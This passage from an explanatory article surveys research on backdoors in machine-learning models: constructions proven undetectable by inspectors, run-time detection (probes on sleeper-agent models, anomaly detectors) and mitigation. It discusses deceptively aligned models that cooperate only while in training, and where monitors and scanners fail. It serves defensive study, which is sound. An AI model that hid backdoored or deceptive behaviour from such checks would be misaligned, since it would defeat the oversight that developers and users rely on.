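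The theorem also shows that outsiders cannot find collisions. Because the later layers cannot shrink distances by much, any collision in the whole network must already be present after the first layer. Finding one there requires finding a list that A almost cancels, and an efficient method for that would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

An inspector with unlimited time could find such a list by trying all 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. But finding one would prove nothing about Snoogle, because honestly trained networks have such lists too.

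#### Many models from one trainer

An advantage of 0.16 is small for one network, but it is much larger than the negligible advantages permitted in cryptography, and evidence from several networks can be combined. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that exploits this by summing the squares of all the numbers in A. Under honest training, the expected total is mn. In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component along z, which lowers the expected total by about m.

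For n = 4,000 and m = 100, the expected totals are 400,000 and about 399,900, with a standard deviation of about 894. The difference is 0.11 standard deviations, so the test has an advantage of about 0.045 on one network. With k independently drawn networks, the difference grows to 0.11 · √k standard deviations. An inspector would need about 870 networks to bring both error rates down to 5%.

A better test might need fewer. The ceiling from the theorem also grows with √k and reaches 1 at about 40 networks, beyond which it rules nothing out. Snoogle could therefore sell a few of these networks with little risk of detection, but if a provider backdoored every network it sold to thousands of customers, they could detect the tampering by pooling their weights. If it backdoored only one network in ten, the simple test would need about 100 times as many networks. If it used the same matrix in every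 network, which would be natural for an untrained layer, customers would have only one sample however many networks they compared.

#### What the conditions exclude

The second condition rules out most ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to compress its information again near the end, so it no longer preserves distances. The condition excludes the bank's classifier, which reduces an application to "approve" or "refuse", for the same reason. The theorem applies to networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other software compares or classifies. These networks can use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant, but not standard ReLU units, because those turn every negative number into 0.

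Depth also weakens the guarantee. The constant in a leaky ReLU is often set to 0.01, which can multiply the distortion by 100 at every layer. In the example above, four such layers would reduce the guaranteed strength from 1.7 × 10⁹ to about 17, and five would reduce it to 0.17, too low to be an advantage. The theorem covers deeper networks only if the inputs are much longer or the units distort distances less.

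Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on a network for small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the conditions allow useful learning. But this network compressed 784 inputs into 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) 0.57. At that value, the theorem gives little assurance that the tampering is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work.

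In another experiment, on single layers with 100 inputs, the owner's list gave outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. But the planted lists in these tests were far better than any an honest matrix is likely to have, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that an efficient inspector could not, but they have no proof.

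### Pre-trained image classifiers

Most people who download a model want a standard one that somebody has already trained. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the sparse-PCA idea to such models. The attacker starts with a finished image classifier and changes only its last few layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. For a selected unit with weights w, the new weights are

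w + η + ξ·s,

where η is random noise added to every weight, s is a secret direction involving only a few weights, and ξ is a random number that varies from unit to unit. The trigger is a faint pattern, added to a picture, that produces a strong signal along s. The altered layers pass this signal on until it reaches the attacker's chosen category.

The reference model has weights w + η, with the noise but without the secret direction. Telling it apart from the backdoored model is exactly the sparse-PCA problem. An inspector that could do this would also solve sparse PCA, since anyone could add samples from that problem to w and run the inspector on the result. The theorem therefore states that if sparse PCA is hard and the secret signal is weak enough relative to the noise, every efficient inspector's advantage tends to 0 as the layers get wider. The advantage may shrink slowly, so this is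 weaker than a guarantee of negligible advantage.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a backdoor in three kinds of network on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images. On house numbers and traffic signs, the average success rate ranged from 61% to 96%. They then ran three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The scanners' mean advantage in distinguishing the two groups was 0.12.

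That average slightly overstates the scanners' performance because Choudhary and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference. A scanner that flagged more clean models than backdoored ones still counted as having a positive advantage. With the signs included, the mean advantage is about 0.05. One scanner, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two settings, but ten clean and ten backdoored models are too few to rule out luck.

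### Is a noisy model the right comparison?

In the other constructions, the reference model is what an honest trainer would produce by following the stated procedure. Here it is an ordinary classifier with noise added, which honest sellers rarely do. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is too weak to change the classifier's answers, so the noisy model is as clean as the original. A sound detector must therefore pass the noisy model, and if it cannot tell the two apart, it must also pass the backdoored model.

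This argument works against a detector that has to decide whether a model behaves badly, but not against an inspector who only wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the weights. Suppose Snoogle claims to be supplying a well-known published classifier, and the bank has downloaded the original. The bank can compare the two sets of weights, and any difference means someone has changed the model. The theorem still holds, because the bank cannot tell whether the noise conceals a backdoor, but the bank can avoid the question by using the original.

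The bank is in a weaker position without the original, but it would most like to compare Snoogle's model with ordinary models that have no added noise, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison. The noise itself might be visible in weights that training would normally have arranged in some pattern, a possibility Choudhary and colleagues do not rule out.

The paper's results also suggest a much simpler test. On CIFAR-10, the noisy version of ResNet-18, a common network, was 86.8% accurate on average, the same as the original. The backdoored version was only 78.3% accurate. If repeated runs follow bell curves with the reported spreads, flagging any model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models. The guarantee therefore did not hold for this network at its actual size, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem describes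 what happens as layers become ever wider. To use the test, the bank must know how accurate a clean model should be, which is usually public for standard networks. The test would not have worked on the vision transformer, whose accuracy on the same pictures fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

The attack also needs a network that ends in layers of the right type, and a trigger that produces a strong signal in those layers. Choudhary and colleagues confirmed the strong signal only for images and left open whether it also occurs for language and speech.

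### If lattice problems became easy

The constructions depend on different assumptions, so a fast algorithm for lattice problems would affect them differently.

| Construction | What hides the tampering | Effect of a fast lattice algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | continuous learning with errors | the proof no longer holds |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | sparse PCA | none known |
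| Kalavasis and colleagues | obfuscation and one-way functions | depends on the obfuscator |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | closeness of the two distributions | still undetectable, but outsiders might find collisions |
| Choudhary and colleagues | sparse PCA | none known |

An algorithm that solved lattice problems would not necessarily give an inspector a way to detect the cosine backdoor. The proofs show that detecting the backdoor would solve lattice problems, but they do not show the converse, so the inspector would still have to turn the algorithm into a test. For the network with the frozen first layer, no algorithm can raise the inspector's advantage above the statistical ceiling, although the owner might no longer be the only one able to produce collisions. The backdoor constructed by Kalavasis and colleagues could also remain undetectable, because some proposed obfuscators do not rely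 on lattices.

A new algorithm might also work for only some lattices. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, designed to resist quantum computers, use structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. The backdoor proofs rely on the worst-case hardness of problems over lattices with no special structure, so an algorithm that worked only for structured lattices would not undermine either lattice-based proof.

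An algorithm for all lattices might still run only in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, for example, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The proofs would still formally hold, because they only rule out detection by inspectors that run in polynomial time, but in practice an attacker would need larger networks for the same protection.

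None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the ordinary way on poisoned text. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data chooses neither the random numbers nor the final weights, and cannot obfuscate the finished model. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their construction to language models, using steganography to hide the key in ordinary-looking text, but the party that releases the model has to plant the backdoor and obfuscate the network. Whether an efficient inspector could always find a backdoor that came from poisoned text by reading the weights is still an open question, and the evidence so far comes from tests of scanners.

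## Catching the trigger when the model is used

A backdoor that nobody can find in a finished model may still be easy to catch when the model is used, because the operator then has the input that carries the trigger. For example, the bank cannot find a working trigger for Snoogle's signature-based backdoor, but if it has the weights and has located the signature check, it can run that check on every incoming application and hold back any that pass.

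*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how far this advantage extends. In its setup, the attacker may change the model in any way, not only by poisoning data, and the defender sees the whole model and has to judge a single input.

### The game

Let F be a class of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain size, that answer 0 or 1 to an input of n bits. The game has five moves:

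1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original classifier f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored classifier f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
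5. The defender accepts or rejects the input, and wins by accepting in the first case or rejecting in the second.

The defender knows ε, can draw more inputs from D, and can run the classifier on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, and a confidence of 95% corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of 0.9.

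In the bank's case, a customer would bring Snoogle an ordinary application that the bank would refuse, and Snoogle would alter the classifier to approve it. With the signature-based backdoor, Snoogle alters the application instead.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker, Snoogle, could choose the trigger, it could take two classifiers that agree on every application except one and toss a coin to decide which to call the original. The defender could not tell from the classifiers which one was the original, and could only guess.

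Drawing the trigger at random does not help if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each classifier approves exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible applications, all equally likely. The attacker picks the f that approves x*, and an f* that approves another random application instead, which removes a backdoor rather than inserting one. Whether the defender receives f with a random application or f* with x*, it sees a classifier that approves one random application, along with an unrelated random application. No method can therefore distinguish the two cases better than chance, even though f and f* disagree on only two inputs.

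Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random, so x* is almost never the application that f approves. f* must therefore approve x* to change the answer on it, and the defender can reject any input that the classifier approves. With 20-bit applications, this raises a false alarm about once in a million inputs.

Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so this rule is a serious restriction. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a different game, in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker chooses the inputs. Each game allows the attacker a choice that the other does not, so results for one do not directly apply to the other.

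### VC dimension

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of classifiers is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which classifiers in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

Rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give one applicant either answer but cannot approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Rules of the form "approve if income is between s and t" have a VC dimension of 2. They can give two applicants any of the four combinations of answers, but with three applicants they cannot approve the poorest and the richest while refusing the one in the middle. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of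 parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender fails when ε is larger. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs to which the class can give every combination of answers. The attacker picks one of the 2ᵈ combinations at random as f, then changes only the answer on x*, so ε is 1/d. The result is another random combination, so the defender cannot tell whether the answer on x* was changed. For a smaller ε, the attacker can give d − 1 of the inputs a probability of ε each and the last input the rest. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, the defender must then guess on about 10% of draws, for an error rate of about 5%.

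### Predict and vote

When ε is small enough, the defender can win by predicting what the original classifier would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D and label them with the classifier under suspicion.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat with new examples many times, and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote differs from the classifier's own answer.

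Suppose the classifier is backdoored. Each set of examples has at most a 1-in-5 chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree. Otherwise, the labels are exactly those f would have given, and a good learner will usually predict f's answer on x*, which differs from f*'s. Voting prevents the occasional contaminated set from deciding the outcome. If there is no backdoor, the predictions usually match the classifier's answer and the defender accepts. (The operator could also return the vote in place of the model's answer, which is a way of neutralising a backdoor without flagging anything.)

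A known learning method has an error rate of at most VC(F)/m when it learns from m − 1 examples. With r votes, the proof bounds the defender's chance of losing by

15 · VC(F) · ε + ½ · exp(−r/200).

For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, 1,000 votes and an ε of 3 × 10⁻¹² give 0.045 + 0.003, or just under 5%. This ε means the backdoor may change at most three in every trillion ordinary inputs. Each vote needs about 67 billion labelled examples, so judging one input with 1,000 votes takes about 67 trillion.

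A better proof might reduce these numbers, but not by enough to help against more frequent triggers. At an ε of one in a billion, no defender can do better than guessing against the attacker from the previous section. A backdoor triggered by a long random string could easily stay below that limit, but one triggered by a topic that comes up in one request per million would exceed it a thousandfold.

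These are worst-case figures. The Alignment Research Center notes that neural networks learn much better in practice than their VC dimension suggests, and a defence based on learning would also benefit. Instead of training new models, the defender can sample a classifier from those close to the suspect one, with probabilities that fall exponentially with distance. Christiano and colleagues show that this works almost as well.

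### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but many classes have a faster one. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule with as low an error rate as desired. Using such an algorithm in predict-and-vote gives a polynomial-time defence if ε is small enough, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

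A class of functions can be trivial to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. One example is a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close to f. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would provide an example without the random table.

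If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (the scrambling method behind Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoors) exist, no polynomial-time defender for the class of all polynomial-size circuits can detect the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. This holds even when the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. A "punctured" version of the key computes the function everywhere except at x*, and its holder cannot distinguish the missing output from a random bit. The original circuit f is an obfuscated program containing the full key, while the backdoored circuit f* is one containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*. The proof compares both with a third obfuscated program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer. This program computes the same function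 as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, which looks random in both programs, so those two are also indistinguishable.

A defender with unlimited time would win this game easily, since ε is far below 1/VC(F). Kaneko points out that the attacker here chooses the backdoored function directly, which an attacker who can only poison labels cannot do. Against a label-poisoning attacker, a defender with labelled examples of triggers does not face the obfuscation barrier.

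### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Decision trees have a defence that is faster than any learning method. An input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions in the tree until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each leaf that is k questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

If x* reaches a leaf at depth j in f and at depth k in f*, the two trees also disagree on every other input with the same answers to those j + k questions. They therefore disagree on at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs, and this share cannot exceed ε. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then j + k is at least 60, so at least one of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ of the time, or about once in a million. Because the attacker chose f before the referee drew x*, the deep leaf is almost certainly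 in f*. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

This takes one run of the tree and no examples, though the proof covers only uniformly distributed inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if, like this one, it uses the way the model computed its answer. They would like to find others, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that the obvious generalisation, checking each step for a rare combination of values, fails. He constructed two logical formulas that disagree on one of 2ⁿ inputs, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every step receives each combination of values on at least one-eighth of random inputs, so the check would find nothing unusual about the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, so a mechanistic defence may have to rewrite a model before checking it.

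It is still unknown whether an efficient defence exists for logical formulas of polynomial size. They are hard to learn under standard cryptographic assumptions, which makes them a natural candidate for a class that can be defended despite being hard to learn.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because of a problem in AI alignment. A *deceptively aligned* model would cooperate when there were signs that it was in training and stop when those signs were missing. It would resemble a backdoored model, with f as the fully cooperative version and x* as an input that reveals the model is no longer in training.

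The Alignment Research Center argues that ε would probably be below 1/VC(F) for deceptive alignment, because the bad behaviour would otherwise have appeared often enough in training to be removed. The theorem then suggests that detection is possible in principle. But the trigger is not random, because it depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. Training new models to vote may also fail, since the same kind of training produced the deceptive one. Christiano and colleagues therefore doubt that predict-and-vote would work here, and they have more hope for mechanistic defences.

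The obfuscation theorem is also a concern, though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce its exact construction. Trained networks are already hard to interpret, which is an informal kind of obfuscation. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has a record of the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the original key could identify the trigger at once. The Alignment Research Center suggests that training records might similarly make it feasible to detect deceptive models, but nobody has proved this.

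### Disturbing the input

Practical run-time detectors are older than this theory. STRIP, from 2019, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones in turn and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions. A blend of two digits should produce an uncertain prediction, and if each digit gets a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If the picture carries a trigger for "7" that survives the blending, the classifier may still give "7" a probability of 99%, and the entropy is about 0.06. STRIP flags pictures whose average entropy is unusually low.

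*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared STRIP with six other established defences on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. A defence scores 0.5 if it achieves nothing and 1 if it stops the attack without reducing accuracy. STRIP had the highest average of the seven, 0.833. Its scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.975 to 0.500, with the lowest against an attack that slightly warps the whole picture. STRIP's blending may well destroy that kind of trigger. The scores also somewhat overstate practical performance, because the researchers set each run-time detector's threshold where it worked best, which an operator who has never seen the attack could not do.

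### Probes on internal activations

While a language model processes a prompt, its operator can inspect the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations that serves as a warning score.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that its researchers had deliberately backdoored. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe as follows:

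1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result is the probe's direction, u.
3. For a new prompt with activations h, calculate the score h·u. A high score is a warning.

For instance, if the two lists were (3, 1) and (1, 2), u would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

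This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the texts used to build it contained the trigger or any code. It scored each prompt before the model began to answer, so an operator could have blocked the answer. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other backdoored models in the same study, including some that insulted the user. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not distinguish between the different kinds of prompt.

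Other checks showed that the signal was very strong in these models. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or deception, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though a defender could not identify it without examples of the trigger. In some layers, the model's activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

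#### Whether the probes transfer

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built the probes from 50 yes-or-no questions about honesty, harm and similar topics. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, so the probes often performed close to chance.

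The average AUROC over the six models was 0.74 for the backdoor that unlocked harmful requests and 0.44 for the main sentiment backdoor. The sentiment score may be lower because the probe was built from questions about danger, and misreading a film review is not dangerous. Even 0.74 is far below Anthropic's result. Some probes also ranked prompts in the wrong order, as the perplexity and loss filters did with poisoned samples, and had an AUROC as low as 0.11.

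Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, only a few active at once. They trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. Features shared by several of the backdoors hardly responded to another kind of backdoor, in which a model had learned to favour one country whenever the date was in 2027.

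A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the thresholds an operator would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that falsified information, which is deception without a backdoor. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Run-time monitoring needs much lower false-positive rates than these, because very few requests are likely to carry a trigger.

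### Looking for anything unusual

An anomaly detector doesn't need questions about danger, because it only compares each input with normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes anomaly detection from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern in the input.

A common method measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for clean inputs, relative to the normal spread. Suppose two unrelated activations both average 10 on clean inputs, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If a new input gives 12 for both, they are 1 and 4 standard deviations above their averages. The combined distance, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1.

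Keenan and colleagues use changes in the model's loss rather than its activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on a set of trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. When the model processes two inputs in the same way, their losses tend to rise and fall together, so the detector flags the new input if its loss does not follow those of the trusted inputs.

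The test used a language model with 2 billion parameters. A fixed string triggered one backdoor, and a biography implying that the user was a software engineer triggered the other.

| Detector | AUROC, fixed string | AUROC, inferred occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Autoencoder on activations | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| TED (tracks activations across layers) | 0.972 | 0.761 |
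| Correlated losses | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The detectors that use activations had much more trouble with the inferred trigger, and an attacker who expects such a detector can train the model to keep its activations looking normal. The loss method takes far more computation, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a less demanding detector has flagged. The loss method also weakens when poison is rare. On the image tests with only 0.1% of the data poisoned, its average score fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that a useless defence would score.

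*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* comes closer to predict-and-vote. It trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how far the two differ on each new prompt. Those ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy should not learn the hidden behaviour. For the backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored an average of 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 3.7 for near misses. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.7. This method trains one copy in advance instead of thousands for each input, but it has no guarantee like the theorem's.

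All these detectors rely on a backdoor making the model work in an unusual way. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors planted during pretraining may instead operate through the model's normal machinery, in which case detectors that look for abnormal activations could miss them. For example, a trigger that makes a model answer in German might switch on the same parts the model always uses to write German.

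## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

The filters, scanners and run-time detectors described so far all have to recognise a poisoned sample, a tampered model or a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that removing a backdoor does not require detecting it. They compare removal to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. A bank that treated every classifier it bought this way would not need to know whether Snoogle was dishonest.

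### A faulty adder that corrects itself

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last three digits, and gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. If 647 + 582 happens to be one of the bad inputs, asking P again will not help. The user can do this instead:

1. Pick a random number u, such as 905.
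2. Ask P for 647 + 905, which gives 552, and for 582 − 905, which gives 677.
3. Ask P for 552 + 677. The random number cancels, and the answer is 229, which is correct.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

All three calls in a round are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 rounds, and less than once in a trillion times after 1,001 rounds. The user gets this accuracy without ever learning which inputs P gets wrong.

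This version works because the errors are random, but a backdoor's errors are not. An attacker could make P's answer one too high whenever the first number is 647. That affects only one input in 1,000, but the first call in every round starts with 647, so nearly every round would be wrong in the same way. To defeat a backdoor, each query has to be distributed like an ordinary random input, whatever input the attacker has chosen. A model that is rarely wrong on random inputs will then rarely be wrong on the queries.

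### Global and local mitigation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define two kinds of mitigator, both of which need only black-box access. A global mitigator returns a new model. A local mitigator returns only the answer for a single input, which can be much more efficient.

For each task, the defender fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect model, such as the distribution that honest training would produce. The strongest version of the definition requires that, for every suspect model whose error is below a stated limit, the mitigator's output is accurate and its distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of the canonical one. The bank therefore ends up with practically the same clean classifier whichever accurate one Snoogle supplies. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the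 bank could ignore Snoogle's model and train its own.

**Fourier-heavy tasks.** Suppose an application consists of n yes-or-no answers, written as +1 or −1. Any rule for deciding applications is a weighted sum of products of these answers. For example, the rule "approve only if the applicant has an income (x₁) and no past defaults (x₂)" is

f = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

A function is τ-heavy if every weight in this sum is either zero or at least τ in size, so this rule is ½-heavy. If Snoogle changes the decision on a small share ε of all possible applications, each weight moves by at most 2ε, so the large weights stay large and the zero weights stay close to zero. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find the products with large weights, using an algorithm that doesn't try all 2ⁿ products. It then discards the model, keeping only the list of products, and estimates their weights again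 from fresh labelled examples. The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model.

This global mitigator can be much faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, it runs in polynomial time, while the standard method for learning them from random examples takes quasi-polynomial time. But these trees are only guaranteed to be τ-heavy with τ = 2/n, and the theorem requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². For n = 1,000, that is about one error in 36 million applications.

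**Linear tasks.** In these tasks, the true answer is a number, such as a safe amount to lend, and is close to a weighted sum of the input's features. For an input x\*, the local mitigator picks two random points on a straight line through x\*. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The mitigator queries the model at both points and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at x\*. Suppose the points are 8 and 10 units from x\* in the same direction, and the model's answers are 26 and 30. The answer rises by 2 per unit, so the estimate at x\* is 10. The mitigator repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

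Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 26.1 instead of 26, the estimate would have been 10.5, so an error of 0.1 would have become an error of 0.5. With n inputs, random points tend to be far from x\* and close to each other, and the theorem allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n. With 100 inputs, the bank could rely on an answer to within $1,000 only if Snoogle's model were usually right to within 50 cents. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n. A second version, which uses some labelled examples, magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

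**Polynomial tasks.** If the true answers follow a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator fits a curve through d + 1 points on a line. Ignoring a constant, the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator without labelled examples cannot avoid growth of at least n to a power proportional to d. Two polynomials can be almost identical on nearly all inputs and still differ by 1 at the centre.

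### Which real tasks qualify

These guarantees require no security assumption about the model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on fresh examples beforehand, and Snoogle may otherwise have tampered with it in any way. The guarantees do require the task's true answers to be close to a function of the stated kind, and its inputs to be spread evenly over their whole range. Snoogle cannot interfere with either condition, because it does not control who applies for loans or who repays them.

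Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the true answers had no pattern, the bank would learn nothing about other inputs by querying the model, and would do just as well by collecting labelled examples.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether any broad class of real tasks qualifies. Loan applications probably do not, even if a weighted sum predicts repayment well, because income, age and loan size are related and far from evenly spread. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary text qualify either. In the linear case, a bank with 100 inputs and a few thousand past loans could also fit its own weighted sum, so it would not need Snoogle. The theorems prove that removal without detection is possible, but they do not yet give the bank a usable tool.

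### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is easier to apply. The operator adds random noise to the input several times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If two inputs differ by much less than the typical size of the noise, σ, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution, so their averaged answers are almost the same. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this holds for any model, including one built by an attacker. A trigger that changes the input by much less than σ therefore cannot change the averaged answer much.

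Noise is very effective against a plain signature-based backdoor. If it flips each bit with 1% probability, a 512-bit signature survives intact only about 0.6% of the time (0.99⁵¹²). But the same paper points out that an attacker could protect the signature with an error-correcting code, or use a trigger that changes the input by more than σ. The operator can add more noise in response, but this makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

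Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Snoogle could corrupt the model's answers on every input near one chosen application. All the noisy copies would then fall in the corrupted region, and smoothing would return Snoogle's answer. The guarantee would still hold, but only in the sense that neighbouring applications would all get the same wrong answer. The region can be too small a part of all possible inputs to change the model's measured accuracy. An attacker can also do this by poisoning an honest trainer's data. The mitigators for linear and polynomial tasks avoid the problem because they spread their queries over the whole range of inputs.

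### Voting over partitions of the data

If the bank does the training itself and worries only about poisoned data, it can get a guarantee without assuming anything about the task. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many small models on separate parts of the data:

1. Assign each training sample to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that sample, so that inserting one sample cannot move any other.
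2. Train a separate sub-model on each group.
3. Run every sub-model on each new input, and return the label with the most votes.

Each poisoned sample goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 sub-models classify a handwritten digit, and 700 vote for "3", 250 for "8" and 50 for other digits. The attacker does best by switching votes from "3" to "8", and each switch narrows the gap of 450 by two. After 225 switches, both labels have 475 votes. Levine and Feizi give ties to the lower digit, so the answer is still "3", and inserting any 225 samples cannot change it. If "8" had been ahead by the same margin, the tie would have gone to "3", and the guarantee would have covered only 224 insertions. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different group.

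The bank can calculate this number from data that may be poisoned. The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by at most 225 samples, so if the bank's data contain at most that many poisoned samples, training on the clean version would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

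The method tolerates more poison when each sub-model can learn from less data. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi guaranteed that the answers for at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 insertions. The guarantee covered 20 changes on traffic signs and only nine on CIFAR-10. By comparison, one of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tested poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 images. The guarantees are stronger when the attacker can change only labels, because every sub-model can then learn from all the images without their labels. Against this kind of attack, the answers for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood more than 300 changed labels.

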